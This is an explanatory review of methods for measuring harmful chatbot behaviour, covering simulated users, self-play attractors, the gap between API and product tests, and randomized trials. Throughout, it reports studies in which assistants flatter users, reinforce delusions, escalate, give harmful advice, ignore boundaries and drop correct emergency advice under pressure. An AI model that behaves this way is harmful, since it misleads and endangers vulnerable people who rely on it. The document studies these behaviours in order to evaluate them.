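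The bound holds only if the mismatch continues at every turn. A label that depends on one early event might cause one large error and none afterward. The theorem also concerns the correction weight, and the spread of an uncorrected harm rate may not grow the same way. As a practical check, Tennenholtz and colleagues measured how many words users wrote in shopping conversations. With the standard simulator, the variance was 1.8 times the human value in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in those with six or more turns.

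### Removing the old assistant from the user

The most direct remedy is to describe the user only by what was true before the conversation, such as their goal or existing beliefs. Even a trait like "easily frustrated" does not qualify if an annotator inferred it from the complete conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues derived their "cognitive profiles" from complete conversations, so the profiles may not fully meet this condition.

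A second remedy lets the simulated user's state change during the conversation. Before each message, the simulator generates the user's current mood or aim using only the conversation so far, then writes a message to match.

If the evaluator still needs a label for the whole conversation, the remaining option is to train the simulator with a description of its assistant, such as the system prompt. The simulator can then learn that "ends up frustrated" means something different with a helpful assistant than with a less helpful one. This relies on the simulator generalising to assistants it has not seen. If a product's instructions are hidden, the evaluator would have to write the description from observed behaviour. When Tennenholtz and colleagues combined assistant descriptions with changing states, the variance in word counts stayed within 7% of the human value at every length.

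The targeted tests combine a starting mood with a fixed rule for how that mood changes. The table shows the percentage of shopping conversations in which users became frustrated with each of four assistants that the simulator had not been trained on.

| Assistant | Real users | Simulated, labelled "ends frustrated" | Simulated, average reactions | Simulated, low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, verbose expert | 13.4 | 77.4 | 14.8 | 38.6 |
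| Empathetic listener | 8.1 | 78.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Very terse matchmaker | 11.9 | 75.6 | 16.6 | 32.4 |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9 | 75.2 | 11.0 | 14.6 |

The four assistants look alike on the outcome label but differ clearly when tested with the simulated impatient user. Some of the expert's 38.6% follows from the rule that makes this user lose patience with long-winded replies, and the test doesn't show whether real impatient people react that way.

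### A user labelled "delusional"

The same mistake is easy to make with delusions. Suppose 100 people bring an odd theory to a flattering assistant and 60 end up convinced of it, whereas only 15 would have with a candid assistant. A researcher reads the 100 logs, labels 60 of the users "delusional" and instructs a simulator to play them that way. When the simulated users talk to the candid assistant, about 60 will still express the delusion, because their instructions require it. The researcher therefore misses the real difference of 45 people between the two assistants and concludes that the users were responsible.

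The label also moves the delusion to the start of the conversation. If a real user wondered about a pattern in the first message and announced a cosmic mission in the eightieth, the simulated user announces the mission immediately. The test then measures how an assistant handles an established delusion, but gives little evidence about whether the assistant would have encouraged one.

A better description would use the first message, or something the person wrote before using the chatbot. The evaluator might describe a user who thinks the theory is probably wrong but exciting, becomes more confident when the assistant agrees, and reconsiders when the assistant points to a specific error. Nobody knows the right strength for these reactions, so the evaluator should try several and report how much the result changes.

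*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a simulated user that reacts according to an equation. The user starts with even odds on two hypotheses and updates them over 100 rounds of conversation using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. This user has no unstated traits that could drift, so any difference in outcomes between levels of sycophancy must come from the chatbot. A drawback is that the user and chatbot exchange data points instead of language.

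In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from a Reddit archive of April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. One group of people had written at least 100 posts in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, and a matched group had avoided mental health forums. GPT-5-nano imitated each person based on five of their posts and talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or with a small Llama or Qwen model. On a scale from 0 to 1, delusion-related language rose by about 0.02 per turn in the first group and fell slightly in the other.

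No chatbot can have caused those posts, so the users' starting traits are free of look-ahead bias. The rise is harder to attribute. It was nearly the same with all three assistants (0.018 to 0.021 per turn), although Moore, Mock and colleagues found very large differences between models when they replayed real delusional conversations. GPT-5-nano may have been elaborating on the posts by itself, and Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may have reinforced each other. The assistants had some influence, because the user's score fell when the researchers gave the assistants the current score at every turn. Running the same simulated users against a fixed set of bland replies would show how much of the rise occurs without encouragement.

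### Changing one trait without changing others

An evaluator comparing two assistants needs a simulated user who stays the same with both. To compare an insistent user with a hesitant one, the evaluator needs two simulated users who differ only in insistence. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can simulate users this way.

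In one of their tests, the prompt describes a person who either likes or avoids risk. The model then chooses between two sales regions, one with variable sales and one with stable sales, and separately between a bright orange phone case and a grey one. Changing the person's attitude to risk should affect the choice of region but not the choice of phone case. The researchers compared prompts that left colour preference unstated, gave a definite preference, or declared no preference. If the prompt declares no preference, the split between orange and grey should stay the same when the attitude to risk changes, but it need not be even.

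Ren and colleagues ran this on five open models and 477 test worlds, which are invented situations with known rules for what should matter. They counted a world as affected if changing the intended trait shifted the unrelated choice by more than 0.15 in total variation distance, which for two options means 15 percentage points. With a definite preference, 0–3.6% of worlds were affected, compared with 37.7–76.3%, depending on the model, with a declaration of no preference. They call this difference the *neutrality gap*.

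The gap can distort the effect an experiment is meant to estimate. In 60 simulated investment decisions, the prompt said that the person had no colour preference and that the funds' brochure colours were random. When the riskier fund had the vivid brochure, describing the person as a risk-taker raised the chance of choosing that fund by 95.0 percentage points. When the researchers swapped the colours, the same description raised it by only 69.5 points. The brochure colours shifted the estimate by an average of 25.5 points across five models, with large shifts in three and almost none in two.

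Asking the simulator whether it has understood is not a sufficient check, because two of the models with large shifts correctly reported the lack of a colour preference at least 97% of the time. With longer backstories, 40.5–71.1% of worlds were still affected. Ren and colleagues traced most of the unwanted influence to the model referring back to the description of the person's attitude to risk as it weighs the options. Preventing this reduced the influence by 72–88% but also removed nearly all of the intended effect on risky choices.

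An evaluator who changes a simulated user's description from "hesitant" to "insistent" may also get a user who seems angrier, less educated or more isolated. If the assistant then flatters more, insistence may not be the reason. Adding "the user is in no particular mood" probably won't help. A definite mood is more likely to stay fixed, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison with several moods and see whether the effect of insistence persists. Most of Ren and colleagues' evidence comes from choices between two options, so the size of the problem in free conversation is less certain.

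### Choosing a baseline user

An estimate of how much a user contributed to a harmful output depends on which simulated user replaces them. Suppose an assistant gives a harmful reply in 12% of conversations with an insistent user, 2% with a neutral user, 7% with one who accepts every suggestion and 1% with one who questions praise. Insistence then adds 10, 5 or 11 percentage points, respectively, and each figure is correct for its own comparison.

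A neutral user states the facts and asks for an assessment without favouring an answer. This is usually the best baseline for measuring the effect of the user's opinion, but neutrality is hard to maintain after the opening message. The user has to write something after each reply, and even a polite "thanks, go on" gives some approval. This is another reason to check the simulated user's messages instead of assuming they follow the instruction to be neutral.

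A simulated user who accepts every suggestion, like the scripted viewers used to study YouTube, shows where an assistant leads someone who never resists. This is useful when the harm begins with the assistant's suggestions. However, the user's approval still influences the result.

Evaluators who simulate a user who pushes back have to specify what the user opposes. In *SIM-UT*, a simulated patient pushed the chatbot towards harm by playing down a symptom after the chatbot had correctly advised emergency care. The patient gave no new medical information, but the chatbot withdrew the advice. A simulated user can also resist harmful behaviour, for example by replying "please stop complimenting me and check the maths". If the assistant still flatters that user, the user's wishes cannot explain its tendency to flatter.

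How often a simulated user pushes back also matters. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined public chat logs in which an assistant took a clear position on something the user had said. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant challenged them and 8.2% after it endorsed their view. A simulated user who objects every time is therefore a stress test rather than a realistic imitation of these users.

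### Conversations without a human

An evaluator can also remove the human role and let two copies of a model talk to each other, which researchers call *self-play*. These conversations often end up in similar places, called *attractor states*, whatever the starting topic. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the best-known case, in which Anthropic found that pairs of Claude Opus 4 instances drifted from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols in more than 90% of conversations. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

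Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and compared the meaning of their final replies. They report that each model ended in its own region, citing a separation score above 1 for every model. That score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own final replies. Since the average distance already includes that spread, the score would exceed 1 even if the two models' final replies overlapped completely. It is better evidence that repeated runs returned to similar regions and that the models differed in style. Claude Haiku, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did.

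Because self-play involves no person, a pattern that recurs across topics in one model but not in another is good evidence of a disposition. It does not show how the model would behave with an impartial partner, because each copy steers the other. One proposed explanation for the bliss state is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what it receives. If every message strengthened a theme by 5%, 60 messages would multiply it by about 19. If only the assistant's 30 messages strengthened it and the person's messages left it unchanged, the factor would be about 4. A person who weakened it by 5% with each message would roughly cancel the growth. The same disposition could therefore be dramatic in self-play and barely noticeable with most people, but still matter a great deal for the few who return the model's enthusiasm.

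A model can reach an attractor without becoming harmful. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message self-play conversations and then gave the models safety tests. Several models reached the bliss state, but conversation generally made their answers safer, and the answers given after the bliss state were the safest overall. The tests included requests for hazardous scientific information, but a model could refuse all of these and still tell a user that their theory will change the world. Ko and Geiping also did not find that self-play consistently pushed models towards more extreme positions on the topics they debated.

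When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each model usually moved partway towards its partner's usual endpoint. On a scale where 0 means staying at its own endpoint and 1 means reaching its partner's, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering than those partners were in self-play.

A simulated user is itself a model, and if it tends to flatter, it can make the assistant look more sycophantic than it would be with a person. Evaluators should therefore repeat the test with simulators from at least two developers. If the assistants rank differently with different simulators, the ranking depends on the simulator as well as the assistants.

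## Checking simulated users and test settings against real use

A simulated user can be the same for every assistant and still behave unlike the people who use the product. To compare two models fairly, it has to react to each as people would. For example, if people argue with an assistant that corrects them and relax with one that flatters them, the simulated user should too. The test setting can also differ from real use, since most evaluators reach a model through the developer's *programming interface*, a direct connection for software, while most people use a chat product.

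### Simulated and real customers

The two most detailed comparisons of simulated users with people use τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead, covering 165 tasks with three conversations per task. The researchers also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

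The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulators also tended to give every detail at the start. When something went wrong, they tended to try another approach, while people were more likely to complain. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. On a 0–100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small trial, the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to imitate the human habits they had found. Its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because some of its habits became more like people's and others became less so.

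Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users represent some groups worse than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom did four retail tasks with an AI agent. The tasks came from a pool of 18 that the agent had already tried five times each with a simulated user. The pool had three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. The agent's average success rate was almost the same with American speakers of Standard American English, at 50.6%, but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

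The average gap between simulated and real success at each difficulty level was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English speakers. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was as large for Indian participants as for African American Vernacular English speakers (18.9 points). Regression toward the mean probably accounts for part of these gaps, but it can't explain the differences between groups, because everyone drew tasks from the same pool.

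Using simulated users also changed who appeared to be at fault. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the real ones, and the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones. The samples are small and the judgements are the researchers' own. Still, a simulated customer who follows instructions precisely makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining failures are the agent's.

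### Emotional and political conversations

Both studies concern tasks with a definite goal, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations. Someone returning a pair of shoes, for example, has little reason to want the assistant's approval. Evidence from other kinds of conversation is more limited, but most of it also shows that simulated users are easier to deal with than real users.

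In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave seven user simulators the tasks from 1,000 real dialogues on 16 subjects, including mental health and politics. The simulated users gave much more positive feedback, revealed more about themselves and expressed joy more often than real users. Six of the seven simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. However, the researchers selected dialogues in which the user worked on a single task, which leaves out much of the rambling and confiding that worries people about chatbots.

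*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of emotional support, where simulators mostly portray "easy" help-seekers who seldom resist advice or hold anything back. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated simulated users in crisis. Of their ratings, 71.6% matched the suicide risk level the simulator was instructed to portray, and nearly all the others were one level off. The clinicians found the users' communication only "somewhat realistic". Participants in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) rated simulated patients well overall, but one said the dialogue sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie".

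It is hard to know how much to trust such ratings. *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that clinicians may be most familiar with how people talk in therapy, whereas people usually write to chatbots much more directly. A simulated user could therefore sound like a real therapy patient without writing the way people write to chatbots.

Huang avoids this difficulty by comparing simulated messages with what real users wrote at the same point in the same conversation. Real users pushed back more when the assistant challenged their view than when it endorsed it, but a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a judge model considered wrong, Luna pushed back 58.1% of the time, often correcting the belief it was supposed to hold, while real users pushed back 12.2%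 of the time.

This would be a serious flaw in a test of delusions, because the simulated user might break off a spiral that a real person would have continued, making the assistant's endorsement look less harmful than it is. The flaw does not affect all simulators equally. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 adjusted to the assistant's agreement or disagreement about as much as people did, though they pushed back at least twice as often overall. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown lowered its pushback against endorsements of wrong claims from 56.6% to 41.3%, still far above the human rate. Huang did not plan the analysis of right and wrong claims in advance and relied on judge models throughout.

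An average can look right even if the simulator plays the same kind of person every time. To detect this, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, had a model describe how the user behaved in each conversation and sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. They then compared the share of real users in each cluster, P, with the share of simulated users, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

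JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q ÷ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. It rises when a simulator misses behaviour that people show or adds behaviour that they don't. Two sets of real users had a divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best of 24 simulators scored 0.246 for coding and 0.411 for writing, and the one that did best on writing had been trained on some of the same data. A mixture of simulators that behaved differently was closer to real users than either was alone. Since the gap was larger for writing than for coding, it may be larger still for personal conversations, which Mehri and colleagues did not test.

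### Assistant habits inside the simulator

Most simulators are assistant models acting as users, which may explain why they are so cooperative. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in the activations of a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The model reflected on each of 720 real dialogues twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They call the average difference between its activations in the two roles the *user role vector*. It points away from most assistant-like traits, such as being accommodating and cooperative, much as the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues separates an assistant's usual persona from other characters.

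Pushing the model's activations along this direction made its messages shorter and more casual, and made it more willing to give up on a conversation. When given real dialogues and asked when the user would quit, the model predicted quitting in 48% of cases without the push and 67% with the strongest push, but it picked the correct turn in at most 5.9% of cases. In simulated tutoring sessions, the push exaggerated the behaviour in the user's instructions by an average of 17.9 percentage points relative to real users. It could also override individual profiles, so an evaluator comparing an insistent user with a hesitant one might no longer see a difference between them.

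The vector may be more useful for monitoring. Simulated messages tended to seem more like a real user's when activations lay further along the vector, and the activations moved back along it as conversations went on. An evaluator could use this to find when a simulated user starts behaving like a second assistant.

### How an agreeable user can hide harm or create it

An overly agreeable simulated user can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on whether the harmful idea starts with the user or the assistant. Consider two hypothetical assistants. Assistant A corrects a false belief but has a 30% chance of giving in and endorsing it each time the user objects. Assistant B starts with some praise and endorses the belief only if the user welcomes the praise. Suppose real users object three times and welcome the praise 20% of the time, while the simulated user objects once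 and welcomes it 80% of the time.

| | Endorses the belief with real users | Endorses it with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1 − 0.7³ = 66% | 30% |
| Assistant B | 20% | 80% |

The simulation ranks the assistants in the wrong order. Assistant A looks safer than it is because the simulated user gives up too soon, and assistant B looks worse than it is because the simulated user encourages it. A simulated user who describes a crisis plainly in the first message can also make an assistant look safer, because a plain description is easier to respond to well. Recording which party first raised the harmful idea in each conversation helps an evaluator judge whether the simulation is likely to overstate or understate the harm.

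### The same model inside and outside ChatGPT

Even a perfectly realistic simulated user would give misleading results if the evaluator tested something other than the product people use. Kirgis and colleagues measured this mismatch for ChatGPT. They started from Spiral-Bench, a test by Samuel Paech in which one language model plays a user for 20 turns and another grades the assistant's replies. They used 14 of its 30 opening messages: five about mania or psychosis, five about conspiracies and four about other subjects, such as whether AI is conscious.

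The open model Kimi K2 played the user in 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, which produced 1,120 replies. It talked to both models in the chat product and through the *endpoints* (addresses in the programming interface) that OpenAI provides for testing ChatGPT's models. For the chat product, research assistants pasted each message by hand into temporary chats, so that earlier conversations could not affect the replies. Two research assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviours and four positive ones, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total strength per reply.

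| Behaviour | 4o, endpoint | 4o, chat product | 5, endpoint | 5, chat product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalating | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harmful advice | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
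| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the endpoint than in the product. ChatGPT-5 appeared slightly better through the endpoint, but with 14 conversations in each setting, that difference could be chance. Replacing ChatGPT-4o with ChatGPT-5 therefore lowered negative behaviour by 10.75 points through the endpoints but only 5.14 in the product. An evaluator who tested only the endpoints would have estimated about twice the effect that the swap had in the product.

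The averages also don't show how behavior changed during the conversations. ChatGPT-4o's results in the two settings differed most at the start and converged by about turn 15, so the gap might be smaller in longer conversations. In the chat product, the two models referred users to help about equally overall. But ChatGPT-4o did so most around turn 4 and less later, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation continued, when a user in trouble might need it more.

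Kimi K2, which simulated the user, had instructions to play a trusting "seeker" who could be led into delusional thinking but should not start it. The results are therefore mainly evidence of where each assistant leads a willing person, though some opening messages were already grandiose, including one that read "I AM THE AXIS". The researchers had no real conversations to calibrate the simulated user against, and it did not always follow its instructions. In one conversation it claimed to be in an ambulance and then in hospital while still typing, although its prompt discouraged pretending to do things in the real world.

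The two human graders agreed only moderately. Their ratings of strength correlated at 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the negative and positive totals. Kappa for whether a behaviour was present at all was 0.73 for referrals to help and 0.48 for reinforcing delusions, but only 0.20 for sycophancy and 0.13 for harmful advice. The last two are well below the 0.61 among the human raters of delusional chat logs, so the totals deserve more trust than the separate results for sycophancy and harmful advice. The main results held for each human grader and for GPT-5, which also graded every reply. The results are therefore less likely to come from the expectations of the research assistants, who could see which model they were pasting messages into.

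An endpoint's behaviour can also change over time. Spiral-Bench tested ChatGPT-5's endpoint in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October with the same 14 opening messages. By GPT-5's grading, the endpoint showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour in August and roughly the reverse in October. The human graders found a smaller imbalance in October, about 2.6 to 1. ChatGPT-4o's endpoint gave similar results both times, so a change in the simulated user or the grader probably does not explain the difference. OpenAI can replace the model behind an endpoint without changing the endpoint's name, so a finding about "ChatGPT-5" needs to include the test date.

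### What the product adds

The user had the same instructions in both settings, so if the same model also runs in both, the gap between them comes from the layers around the model. These include the system prompt, safety filters, tools and any *router* that passes sensitive conversations to a different model. An endpoint may lack some or all of these layers. Outsiders cannot confirm that the model is the same, and if OpenAI serves differently trained versions in the two settings, some of the gap comes from the difference between models.

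Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found such gaps at three companies. They sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chat product and the programming interface, using new chats with memory turned off. One of their nine tests used 100 pairs of posts about personal conflicts, in which the second post reversed who was in the wrong. A sycophantic model sides with the author both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28.4 percentage points more often in the chat product than through the programming interface, and one version of Gemini 3 Flash did so 19.0 points more often. ChatGPT-4o's gap in Kirgis and colleagues' study was in the opposite direction, so no standard correction can convert a programming interface result into an estimate for a product.

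Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the products' behaviour through the programming interface. Adding publicly circulated versions of the system prompts reduced the average gap across tests only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness and reasoning settings did not close the gap either. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could have a larger effect. For now, outsiders have to test a product directly to learn how it behaves.

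### How ImpactBench chose its simulated user

Recent benchmarks have started to test their simulated users before relying on them. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on 809 behaviours, such as encouraging dependence or supporting a user's own judgement, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a project released in October 2026. They simulated teenage and adult users in 48,540 conversations of at most six turns each.

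To choose a simulator, the researchers had six models play the user in the same ten scenarios. Five experts from the project rated how realistic each user seemed, without knowing which model was playing it. Claude Sonnet 5 came first, 0.42 standard deviations above the average, followed by Grok 4.3 at 0.04. With only ten conversations per model, this is modest evidence that Claude Sonnet 5 was the best choice. It was also one of the ten models under test, so in some conversations it played both the user and the assistant.

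The simulated user improvises most of its messages but has fixed objectives, called *anchors*, at certain turns. For example, a user who is choosing between two courses might mention a deadline at turn three. Anchors made repeated conversations more alike. Pairs of runs disagreed on 18.9% of the objectives they covered without anchors, and 6.1% with them. When the researchers told the simulator to try to make the model fail, the rate of detected failures rose from 35.9% to 39.8%, but the interval for the change included zero (−3.7 to 12.0 points). Adding typing errors made no clear difference.

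Ten experts from the project then rated 86 finished conversations. They found 81.4% of the simulated users somewhat or very realistic, and judged that 70.9% put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The realism ratings show that the conversations were plausible, but the researchers did not compare them with real ones. Models avoided harmful behaviours in 53.1% of the relevant conversations. Because most of the simulated users pushed hard, this score reflects how models respond to persistent pressure and does not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

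### Checks before attributing harm

These checks are worth running before using a simulated-user result to attribute harm to a model or its users.

1. **Reactions.** Take real conversations, have the simulator write the user's next message, and compare it with what the person wrote. Do this separately for points where the assistant agreed and where it disagreed.
2. **Construction.** Check that the user's description contains nothing learned from the end of a conversation (look-ahead bias), and that changing one trait leaves unrelated ones alone, including those the prompt declares neutral (the neutrality gap).
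3. **Variety.** Compare the spread of simulated behaviour with that of the people the finding is about, including their dialect, age and subject of conversation.
4. **Other simulators.** Repeat the test with a simulator from another developer and see whether the models keep their ranking.
5. **Pressure.** Run a version in which the user doesn't push, and record who first raised the harmful idea.
6. **Product.** Repeat a sample of conversations in the chat product, with memory both on and off if possible. Report any gap separately from the effects of the user and the model.
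7. **Date.** Record the model version and the day of each run, and rerun a few fixed conversations at the end of the study to see whether the system has changed.
8. **Grading.** Have at least two people grade a sample without knowing which model wrote the replies, and report their agreement for each behaviour. A good overall figure can hide near-random labels for the one behaviour in dispute.

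## Assigning models to people at random and combining the results with logs

Tests with real people don't require researchers to make simulated users realistic. If researchers assign each participant to a model at random, every model gets the same mix of users on average, even for traits that nobody recorded, such as loneliness or a taste for praise. Any difference in harmful replies that is too large to be chance is then due to the assigned model or product.

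A randomized trial also captures each model's effect on what users write next, which a replay from identical histories misses. A company choosing between two models usually wants the total effect, which includes this one. But participants still decide how long to talk and what to reveal, so comparing heavy and light users within a trial remains confounded.

Trials can measure effects on outputs, such as how often the assistant flatters, and effects on people, such as whether they become more certain or more lonely. The two kinds of effect can differ a great deal.

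### How much choosing an assistant matters

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report two experiments in which participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose to discuss it with a human or an AI. Regardless of their choice, they were then randomly assigned to a five-minute text conversation with a human or an AI, and knew which it was. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Usage logs contain mostly people who got the assistant they wanted, so an advantage that exists only among those people could look general in the logs.

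Talking to the AI also made participants more willing to choose it again, whatever their initial preference. The mix of users in a log may therefore partly result from earlier use of the same assistant.

Dropping participants after assignment can weaken a trial like this one. Shi and colleagues excluded some conversations, including those in which either side sent fewer than three messages. They kept 89% of the people assigned to the AI but only about 78% of those assigned to confide in a human. If the excluded people differed between the groups, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

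Personal taste also affects who uses a flattering assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

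### Assigned style and chosen amount of use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

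The assigned version affected the replies. An automated classifier labelled 47.4% of text replies as empathetic, compared with 42.7% for the engaging voice and 28.5% for the neutral one. The engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in 14.2% of messages, compared with 3.2% for text. Voice alone may not explain these differences, because each voice version also had its own system prompt.

Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot, and their averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Longer conversations may have caused this, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more because they were lonely. Random assignment to text or voice cannot separate these explanations.

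Fang and colleagues also found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who talked for the same amount of time. But the version people were assigned affected how long they talked, so adjusting for time compares different kinds of people. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and engaging-voice users averaged 6.2, so someone who talked for six minutes was typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however much they used it, avoids this problem.

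Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every participant had a chatbot, so the season or something else might explain the fall. Comparing participants by assigned topic is more informative. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026), which appears to describe the same trial, reports that after daily personal conversations, participants' preference for human support fell by 10.3% and their preference for AI support rose by 11.6%. Shi and colleagues found such a shift only when the conversations were personal. Because the topics were assigned at random, a general trend over the month cannot explain that difference.

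### Trials that change how the model behaves

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured models' outputs separately from their effects on people. To measure outputs, they gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

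In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant for eight rounds. Those with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower. They also trusted the assistant more. In a separate experiment, 804 people read a single reply about an invented conflict, and the effects were larger (2.04 and 1.45 points). Neither experiment had a group without AI, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic assistant lowered people's willingness to repair the relationship or the other assistant raised it.

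In a longer trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant for three weeks or had no assigned AI. Users of the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend measurably less time with other people.

Participants can steer a model away from the behaviour that researchers assigned it, as the therapist in Fresh and Shin's example does with the rude chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made this harder by adjusting a Llama model's activations instead of its instructions. When users in simulated conversations asked for a change of style, for example to "act more like a tool", models with prompted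 personas moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the adjusted model moved by less than 0.25.

Kirk and colleagues then assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of this adjustment, from cold and formal (−1) to strongly relationship-seeking (+1). A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and shows interest in the user as a friend might. Participants talked to their assigned model every weekday for four weeks.

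The effects on people followed a different pattern from the effects on outputs. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy rose steadily with the adjustment, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. But participants' attachment to the model and their wish for AI companionship in future were greatest at +0.5 and lower at +1. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, but these versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

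*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a condition without AI and measured outputs in two ways. Each of its 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to save or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to no chat, an ordinary assistant or an assistant instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, also chosen at random.

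The researchers measured sycophancy by comparing how often the assistant raised an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning and when it opposed that leaning. They made this comparison for whole conversations and for the assistant's first replies to standard opening messages. Participants' later behaviour could not affect those first replies.

| | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
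|---|---|---|
| Slant towards the user's leaning, first replies | 23.4 points | 66.2 points |
| Slant towards the user's leaning, whole conversations | 28.7 points | 58.7 points |
| Change in the gap between users who leaned opposite ways, compared with no chat | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 standard deviations |

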